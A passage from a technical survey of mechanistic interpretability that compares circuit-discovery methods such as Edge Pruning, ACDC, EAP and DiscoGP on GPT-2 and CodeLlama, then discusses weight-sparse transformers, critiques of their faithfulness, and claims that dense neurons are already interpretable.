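The trained model beats the random encoder by 33 points on sentence structure, which is good evidence that its encoder had learned something relevant. On parts of speech the lead is only six points, probably because many words have one usual part of speech and the random encoder still received trained word vectors.

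The control also shows that choosing which weights to keep is a form of training. Combined with a trained final layer, the search got 54 per cent of the sentence structure right from an untrained encoder. Part of a subnetwork's performance on a task may therefore come from the search, and the same concern applies to circuits.

### A mask on every connection

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) froze the whole model, added no new layers, and masked the connections between components. Component $j$ connects to a later component $i$ because $i$ takes the residual stream as input, and the stream contains the output of $j$. GPT-2 Small, the model in most of these studies, has about 32,000 connections.

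Their main task was indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model has to continue a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". For each prompt there is a corrupted version with other names. If $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the original prompt and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the corrupted one, component $i$ receives

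$$x_i = \sum_{j} \big(z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big)$$

A mask $z_{ji}$ of 1 keeps the connection, and a mask of 0 replaces its value with the one from the corrupted prompt. An ordinary transformer adds all component outputs into one total, so it cannot remove an output from the input of only one later component. Edge Pruning therefore stores every output separately, which takes more memory.

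Training works as follows:

1. The masks follow a hard concrete distribution, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-word probabilities of the full model and those of the masked one.
2. A second term, $\lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$, pushes the share of removed connections $s$ towards a target $t$. Gradient ascent adjusts both multipliers.
3. The target rises from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Its final value can be as high as 1.1, which no network can reach, because the actual share tends to lag behind.
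4. At the end, a threshold turns every mask into 0 or 1. It usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to reach high sparsity with masks on connections alone, so they also gave each component a mask that can remove all its outgoing connections at once.

This loss, unlike Voita and colleagues' translation loss, measures how much the circuit's output differs from that of the model being explained. So if GPT-2 outputs the wrong name, the circuit should output the same wrong name.

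### Greedy search and linear approximation

Two earlier methods look for the same kind of circuit. ACDC, from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces one connection at a time with its corrupted value and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on a task of comparing years, ACDC kept 68 connections in GPT-2 Small and recovered all five types of component in the known circuit. However, ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection.

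Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the loss $L$:

$$\text{score}(j \to i) = (\tilde{y}_j - y_j) \cdot \nabla_{x_i} L$$

It then keeps the connections with the highest scores. This is fast but inaccurate. On one task, the estimates explained only about 27 per cent of the variation in the exact effects, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original input.

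When two connections carry the same information and either is enough for the right name, ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning are all unlikely to return both. ACDC tests the first, removes it because nothing changes, and then has to keep the second. EAP may discard both, because a small change to either has no effect while the other is intact. Edge Pruning sometimes closes both at random during training, so it can learn that one of them is necessary, but the penalty discourages it from keeping the other.

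Which connection ACDC keeps then depends on the order of the tests. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer. On IOI, the resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections were in every circuit.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI with about 3.4 per cent of the connections kept. Lower divergence from the full model is better:

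| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The main result is that a circuit from Edge Pruning with 98.8 per cent of the connections removed was as faithful as one from ACDC with 96.8 per cent removed, which had 2.65 times as many connections. Matching ACDC's faithfulness was probably easy, because choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, and ACDC had a higher divergence than that at nearly the same sparsity. On two simpler tasks, the methods performed much more similarly.

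Later comparisons give a different ranking. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, measures how much of a model's preference for the right answer a circuit recovers, at ten circuit sizes from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections. Its scores are average distances from full recovery, so 0 is best. UGS is another method that learns masks, and exact patching measures the effect of each connection separately.

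| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

EAP-IG did best overall, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends it as the default. But the benchmark score depends little on very small circuits, because sizes up to 5 per cent of the connections make up only a twentieth of the average. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2 per cent of the connections and everything from 5 per cent upwards would score about 0.03, the same as EAP on GPT-2. This may be why EAP looks so much better here than in the tests of Bhaskar and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues did not test Edge Pruning.

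In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared methods using circuits of 963 connections for IOI. The circuits from EAP-IG gave the same answer as GPT-2 in 98.1 per cent of cases, those from ACDC in 94.7, those from EAP in 90.5 and those from a mask-learning method called Edge-SP in 85.6. Edge-SP had at most 300 training updates, a tenth of the usual number for Edge Pruning, so its lower score isn't strong evidence against learned masks. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective strategies in a competition on the MIB benchmark included combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects.

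### Compiled programs and a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on circuits that were already known, using Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer. One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are x, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. The second program needed some experimentation with the training settings, which would be harder to get right without a known answer. Compiled transformers are also much tidier than trained ones.

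They then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3,872,820 connections. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". They looked for one circuit using prompts that contained an instruction and another using prompts that contained three solved examples.

| Connections kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
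| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Shared by both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04 per cent of the connections and comes within three points of the full model on its own type of prompt. The connections that the two circuits share make up 62.7 per cent of the smaller one. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both types of prompt.

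The two CodeLlama circuits share 35 per cent of all the connections that appear in either one. When they ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 from 12 random starting points, circuits for the same task overlapped by 50 to 70 per cent on this measure. Part of the difference between the CodeLlama circuits could therefore come from chance in the search rather than from the prompts. Even a circuit of 1,041 connections was too large for them to interpret as a whole. They described two heads that seem to work together on expressions such as "a or b", and left the rest for later work.

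### What a removed connection still carries

The original and corrupted IOI prompts differ in little more than the names, so a removed connection still transmits the information they share, such as the grammar and the fact that a name should come next. An Edge Pruning circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between names when the rest of the network supplies this shared information.

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) consider this too lenient. They measured the cosine similarity between what each connection carries on the original prompt and on the corrupted one. On IOI it averaged 0.996, compared with 0.597 when they used an unrelated sentence in place of the corrupted prompt. When they set the removed connections to zero instead, ACDC's circuit chose the right name only 51.6 per cent of the time, which is about chance.

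This shows that ACDC's circuit cannot work on its own. The circuit may still be right about the choice between names, because ACDC searched with one replacement and Yu and colleagues tested with another. We also can't conclude from a similarity of 0.996 that the removed connections reveal the right name, because the difference between two names may be a small part of a long vector.

Less extreme choices of replacement also affect the result. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the 26-head IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. The circuit recovered 96 per cent of GPT-2's average preference for the right name when average values replaced the removed parts, but 64 per cent when values from another prompt replaced them.

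Geng and colleagues examined whether faithfulness scores rank the better of two equal-sized circuits higher. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts when the removed parts were replaced with values from other prompts. The KL score, computed with the same kind of replacement, ranked the worse circuit higher in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs from four search methods. Among altered versions of a known circuit for comparing years, the rate was 4 per cent with values from other prompts and 53 per cent when the removed parts were set to zero.

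The first result is a minor concern, because the preferred circuit was only one or two points worse on average. The two measures can also disagree harmlessly, since a tiny change in probability can reverse a close decision. The increase with zeros is large partly because the measure used for comparison never used zeros. Geng and colleagues also took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored the full model's values on some of the removed connections. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, including on new prompts. They had up to 50 random attempts per pair, but the result is still good evidence that the replaced values contributed to the wrong rankings.

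### Can the rest of the network still do the task?

If a circuit leaves out a backup, the rest of the network may still be able to do the task. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed connections one at a time, some removals disturbed the circuit but had no effect on the full model, which suggests that the full model had a backup that the circuit lacked.

Yu and colleagues' method, DiscoGP, penalises such omissions. It trains masks with the straight-through estimator, replaces removed parts with zeros, and can mask weights as well as connections. Its objective is

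$$L = L_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer, and the third penalises its size. The completeness loss applies to the complement, which is everything outside the circuit. If $\tilde{p}$ is the probability that the complement gives to each of $K$ possible answers,

$$L_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_{x} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log \tilde{p}(y_k \mid x)$$

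This is lowest when the complement assigns equal probability to all answers. In the example of two connections that carry the same information, keeping only one in the circuit leaves the other in the complement, which then still assigns a higher probability to the right name. The loss therefore favors including both in the circuit, which makes it larger but more complete.

The table gives results for GPT-2 Small on three tasks: choosing a grammatically matching word, IOI, and completing a fact such as the capital of Canada.

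| Task | Method | Connections kept | Circuit accuracy | Complement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | ACDC | 3.0% | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Grammar | DiscoGP, connections | 2.9% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Grammar | DiscoGP, connections and weights | 3.0% | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| IOI | ACDC | 2.5% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| IOI | DiscoGP, connections | 3.0% | 100% | 57.5% |
| IOI | DiscoGP, connections and weights | 2.0% | 100% | 49.2% |
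| Facts | ACDC | 2.6% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Facts | DiscoGP, connections | 3.2% | 96.6% | 0.3% |
| Facts | DiscoGP, connections and weights | 2.1% | 98.5% | 0.3% |

DiscoGP's circuits work without the rest of the network, unlike most of ACDC's. The accuracy of the complement, which is the network with the circuit removed, is hard to interpret. On IOI, both ACDC's circuit and its complement perform at chance, so a complement can fail simply because setting parts of the network to zero has broken it. On the grammar task, where guessing between two forms would give 50 per cent, DiscoGP's complements score 21 and 26 per cent. They pick the wrong form more often than the right one, so they still contain information about which is right.

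### Several circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues used DiscoGP to look for a second IOI circuit, with an added penalty for reusing connections from the first. Both circuits predicted the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, or 4.1 per cent of their combined distinct connections. Chen and colleagues consider this overlap close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

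Both circuits also passed the completeness test, with complements at about 46 per cent accuracy. Yet the first circuit's complement contains more than 90 per cent of the second circuit, which does the task perfectly. A complement can therefore score poorly even when it contains most of another working circuit. It may fail because a few shared connections are missing, or because the thousands of other connections interfere.

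Only 11 connections appeared in every circuit from 20 searches with the penalty. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that there is no common core. But 20 random sets of connections, each as large as these circuits, would almost never share even one, and the 11 shared connections reached more than 90 per cent accuracy by themselves. Three of them, which form a path from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one head in layer 10 to the output, were enough for 86.7 per cent.

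Such a small circuit may not work the way the full model does. The three connections give the head no information about where to attend, so it presumably averages over all the words so far. Wang and colleagues classified this head as one that lowers the scores of the names it attends to. It would then lower the score of "Kristi", which occurs twice, more than that of "Juana", so the circuit would favor the right name simply because it occurs less often.

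Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. Testing the connections by removing one at a time would therefore miss all three, just as leave-one-out misses repeated facts.

There is also evidence against widespread backups. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tested four models by removing the circuit they had found and running EAP-IG again on what was left. The new search recovered almost none of the behaviour. They acknowledge that finding a backup might require a different objective, other data or a much larger set of connections. This result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues, because their second circuit could reuse some of the first, while this test removed the first circuit entirely.

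### The errors that small circuits leave out

An explanation of a model should also account for its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on IOI, where GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. With averages in place of the removed parts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model:

| Circuit | Size | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
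| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The three automatic methods all searched for circuits that match the model's output, including its errors. But errors made up only about 1 per cent of the examples, so keeping a connection that matters only for errors hardly lowers the average loss, and rarely by enough to offset the penalty for keeping it. In a separate ACDC experiment, giving errors half of the total weight raised agreement on them from 9 to 37 per cent but lowered agreement on right answers from 99 to 91 per cent.

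The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce them less often than right answers. On a set of science questions where Gemma-2 was wrong 38 per cent of the time, a circuit with 1 per cent of the connections reproduced 80 per cent of the model's right answers and 54 per cent of its wrong ones. Models also tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and such close decisions are easily changed. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but those on IOI remained.

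The CodeLlama results show a milder version of the same pattern. The instruction circuit gave the same answer as the model in 90 per cent of cases. If all answers were "True" or "False", the accuracies imply that the circuit reproduced about 92 per cent of the model's right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

To find out what was missing, Zhang and colleagues added head outputs at particular word positions to the hand-made IOI circuit. With 63 additions, agreement on errors rose from 14 to 75 per cent on new prompts, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41 per cent. Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. Replacing that information with what the heads would have carried for the word "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit reproduced and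 the original did not. The original circuit had left out the influence of the object, which is irrelevant to solving the task but helps to determine when GPT-2 gets it wrong.

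## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

The CodeLlama circuits from Edge Pruning were hard to interpret partly because they connected large components, such as attention heads, that each contain many weights. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models with nearly every weight at zero, so that a circuit could consist of single neurons and the few weights between them.

### Why scarce weights should keep concepts apart

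A common explanation for unreadable neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons or channels stores the concepts in overlapping patterns. For example, a network can store three concepts in two channels of the residual stream by placing them at equal angles, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Both channels then carry mixtures, and one unit of the first concept also registers as −0.5 units of each of the others. This arrangement takes five non-zero weights. With three channels, each concept could have its own channel, and the network would need only three non-zero weights.

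In a dense model, each additional channel adds a full set of new weights, which limits the number of channels, so concepts have to share them. Gao and colleagues fix the number of non-zero weights and make the model wider, so it has many channels but few weights to connect them. This favors storing concepts in separate channels. A neuron that can use only a few channels also has little room to spread a concept over many of them.

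### Keeping only the largest weights

After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the others to zero. If they kept two weights from a matrix containing 0.30, −0.02, 0.11 and −0.45, then 0.30 and −0.45 would stay unchanged and the other two would become zero. The share of non-zero weights falls gradually during the first half of training, reaching about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limit activations (the outputs of neurons and similar units), but less strictly, allowing about one in four to be non-zero.

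A weight set to zero can return, because the optimiser still computes a gradient for it. But it restarts from zero at every step, so a single update has to make it larger than the smallest weight kept. Gao and colleagues think their method could explore the possible patterns of zeros more efficiently. It also leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

They also tried the hard concrete method of Louizos and colleagues on a small language-modelling task. Its loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity. Under a strong penalty, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so they had to set a minimum value for the penalty. Keeping a fixed number of weights avoids this problem and gives exact control over sparsity.

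To find the circuit for a task, they freeze the trained model and learn a mask over its nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Each node has a learned number. The mask keeps the node if that number is above zero and otherwise fixes its activation at the average over the training data. The search minimises the task loss plus a penalty for every kept node, using a variant of the straight-through estimator based on the slope of a sigmoid. A hard concrete mask did no better in their tests.

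The search has many settings, which Gao and colleagues tuned with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. After each run, they adjusted the number of nodes to reach the target loss exactly and rescaled the model's final scores, though they are not sure the rescaling is justified.

### Twenty tasks in Python

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code written by other language models. They then devised 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as predicting whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark, or whether a line ends in a colon. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right token.

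On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same training loss. An edge is a non-zero weight between two kept nodes. When the researchers removed only the circuit from the sparse model, the model's performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent by construction. The search removes nodes but not single edges, and a dense model has no zero weights, so ten kept channels and ten kept neurons have 100 edges between them, some of which may be unimportant. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on two-layer models trained on simple English stories and counted nodes, which avoids this problem. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns.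 On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
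2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key, the signal that determines which positions the head attends to. It uses the second as its value, the information it copies.
3. At the end of the string, the head sends out a constant query, which matches the key at the opening mark. The head therefore copies the type of that mark to the current position.
4. A positive copy raises the score of the closing double mark, and a negative copy that of the single one.

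To check that the query is constant, they fixed it at one value for all kinds of code. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant value therefore accounts for about 82 per cent of the query's usefulness.

This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the model. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, so the circuit explains nearly all of how the model does this one task, but not everything its nodes do.

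### Counting brackets

A second task is to decide whether a list should end with "]" or "]]". The model first marks every opening bracket. An attention head in layer 2 then averages these marks over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one channel, where a higher value means deeper nesting. A head in layer 4 raises the score of "]]" if this value is above a threshold.

Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the model treats a list as nested when the average exceeds 0.15 (all invented numbers). A flat list of ten tokens with one opening bracket averages 0.10, and a nested list of the same length with two averages 0.20, so the model gets both right. But a nested list of 40 tokens with two opening brackets averages only 0.05, so the model should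 mistake it for a flat one. A comment with stray opening brackets before a flat list should raise the average and lead the model to mistake the list for a nested one.

Both predictions held for the complete sparse model, not just the circuit. The model closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and a misleading comment made it close a flat list with two. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they use an average too. The successful predictions are the paper's strongest evidence that the explanation is faithful, because they were tested on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, and an error in the explanation would probably have shown.

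Gao and colleagues produced the short description of this circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and strengthening others to compensate. They removed one layer that seemed only to amplify the depth signal. Deleting its contribution raised the loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a multiple of the earlier signal raised the loss by 0.0007, so the contribution was mostly redundant. The six remaining channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

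The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigned its value. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers claim to understand this circuit only partially.

### Capability, size and cost

Gao and colleagues plot each model's loss on its training data against the average size of its circuits. The aim is to be low on both:

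| Change | Loss on training data | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer non-zero weights, same total | higher | smaller |
| More weights in total, same number non-zero | lower | smaller |
| More training text | lower | generally larger |

The first change moves a model along a trade-off curve, while the second improves the curve. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights has more possible positions for them and fewer per neuron. This fits the idea that concepts stay separate when weights are scarce and channels are plentiful. However, the circuits did not stay readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

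These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in a sparse model are too scattered to form such blocks. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion in its general-purpose units. Training also computes gradients for all the zero weights. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think it cannot be closed and do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

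### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models might help to explain dense models even if they can't replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with a bridge before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones and a decoder that converts them back.

One part of the loss penalises inaccurate conversions. Another runs the dense model up to layer $i$, crosses the bridge, and finishes in the sparse model. If $h_i$ is the dense model's activation at that point, $f_i$ the encoder, $S_i$ the rest of the sparse model and $y$ the dense model's normal output, this part is

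$$\sum_i \text{KL}\big(y \,\|\, S_i(f_i(h_i))\big)$$

A third part does the same in the opposite direction. The sparse model also learns to predict text as usual. Each mixed run switches between the models only once, because the number of possible mixtures doubles with each layer.

The researchers then used the sparse model to steer the dense one. For a prompt with a double-quoted string, they computed the change to the sparse model's quote-type channel that would make the string look single-quoted. They passed this change through the bridge, and the dense model's probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. A similar change made the dense model treat "return True" more like "while True", which is followed by a colon, but the effect was weaker.

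These two examples show that the dense model contains matching information and uses it, but not that it computes the information in the same way. Two models can both represent the type of a quotation mark but compute it differently, and the bridges were trained to make the two models' activations correspond.

### Circuits that the search may have created

Drori used the same kind of training and pruning but found several signs that the circuits misdescribe the model. One was that pruning could find a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the correct word after "when leo went to the woods," was "is", or "when" if the name was female. This circuit had about 30 nodes and a loss below 0.05. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes, so the nonsensical task was harder, but not by much. Cao and colleagues had already shown that a search over masks can extract some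 grammar from an untrained network.

In another circuit, an attention head attended equally to every word, although in the full model it attends to the earlier name. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were large only at names, but it left out how the model finds the name. Some nodes also changed meaning. One distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

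The circuits failed most clearly on new prompts. The task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The two people had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could use either the gender of the first name, which is correct, or the opposite of the second name's gender, which works only on such prompts. On new prompts where both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second name alone. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new prompts.

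Part of the cause may be a normalisation step that rescales the model's activations to a standard size. Suppose eight nodes each contribute 0.5 towards the right word, in an activation vector of length 10. Together they contribute 40 per cent of the length. If pruning leaves one of these nodes and shrinks the vector to a length of 1.25, that node alone contributes 40 per cent, so after rescaling it has the same effect as all eight did. When Drori fixed the scale at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scale improved the circuits' answers on the new prompts in one model but made them worse in another.

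The criticism applies more to some of Gao and colleagues' results than to others. Drori replaced dropped nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits, and later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although the circuits would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues used averages and tested the bracket circuit's predictions on the full model. But the sixteenfold difference comes from the automatic search, averaged over 20 tasks. They acknowledge that their circuits do not pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant value with any value the node takes on ordinary text.

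### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains a weight's part in one task, but the weight may also serve others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can identify all the places in ordinary text where a weight matters. They tested weights from feed-forward layers in this way:

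1. They set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at each position in a text.
2. They give a language model the passages around the positions that account for 90 per cent of the change.
3. The language model writes 100 short Python functions, each of which tries to identify these positions. For example, a function might return "true" if the current word is "import" or "from".
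4. They score the functions, choose the best one, and test it on text that the language model has not seen.

Let $\text{CE}_0$ be the model's normal loss and $\Delta\text{CE}$ the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. If $\text{CE}_f$ is the loss when the weight is active only where function $f$ is true, and $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is active only where $f$ is false, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f} - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}$$

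A description passes if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the function is true at no more than half of all positions. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the "import" or "from" function had a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

The "robust" column in this table counts only weights whose average score over ten further pieces of text was reliably high:

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
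|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to non-zero weights. Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so they make the fairest comparison. The robust rate is about six times as high in the sparse model.

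Single weights in the dense models usually have tiny effects, which makes their scores noisy. For Pythia-70m, barely half of the variation in scores reflected real differences between weights, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for the sparse models. Some dense weights may therefore fail because their effects are too small to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also did better when comparing weights with effects of similar size, but the dense models had few weights with large effects.

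The test is fairly lenient. If a weight affects each position separately, recovery and inverse always add up to one, so the second condition is redundant. A description can then pass by covering half of the text and three quarters of the effect. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

Descriptions of weights can be more precise than descriptions of neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active mainly at numbers, but its nine non-zero input weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

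Even so, about 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in the better model have no robust description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most parameters in a sparse model are explained if the zeros are included, but training guarantees that result. A description identifies where a weight matters, but not what it does. The descriptions rarely use more than two or three neighbouring tokens, so a weight that matters only inside an unclosed string would probably count as uninterpretable, even though its role is easy to state.

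### Splitting dense weights into components

An alternative is to leave the dense model as it is and look for simple parts that its weights add up to. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), both from 2025, learn such parts and try to make each input depend on only a few of them. A small matrix shows why this can help:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

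For the input (1, 1), the first component gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0). For (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (2, −2). Only one component is needed for each input, but looking at the weights separately would not reveal this, because all four weights in the original matrix are non-zero and each belongs to both components.

These methods also have to avoid the errors that Drori found. One of their developers explains in a comment on Drori's post that removing many parts at once can produce almost any result. If deleting one part raises a score by 3 and deleting another lowers it by 3, deleting both seems harmless, although both matter. SPD therefore removes random subsets of the supposedly unimportant parts during training. A later version uses an adversary to search for the most damaging subset, which in this example would contain only one of the two parts. The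 adversary must choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, because it could otherwise exploit random noise and break even a faithful explanation.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim warn that learned components may reflect the objective used to learn them rather than the model's own computation. Interpreting a sparse model's weights doesn't require learning such components, but it explains only that sparse model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also work with dense models that are already trained. They object that both sparse training and learned sparse representations need a lot of extra computation.

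### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

All this work assumes that the neurons of dense models are hard to read. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

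On this view, many apparent mixtures of concepts are single concepts that have broadened. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would find this combination arbitrary.

The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak responses one includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. Counting poles also raises the estimate, because a neuron with unrelated jobs on its two sides counts as two successes. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but it used an older model, weaker tools and a different measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the two figures as a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026)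 gives a closer comparison. In GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons, though the standard for a "main meaning" may have changed.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Nanda also doubts that good descriptions of many neurons guarantee a complete picture of a model.

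In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published measurements from Goodfire on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate it. But the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to distinguish from passages that activate a neuron with a distinctive topic. In a harder test, the language model predicted a neuron's activity token by token. Replacing the neuron's activity with these predictions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. This test covered only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

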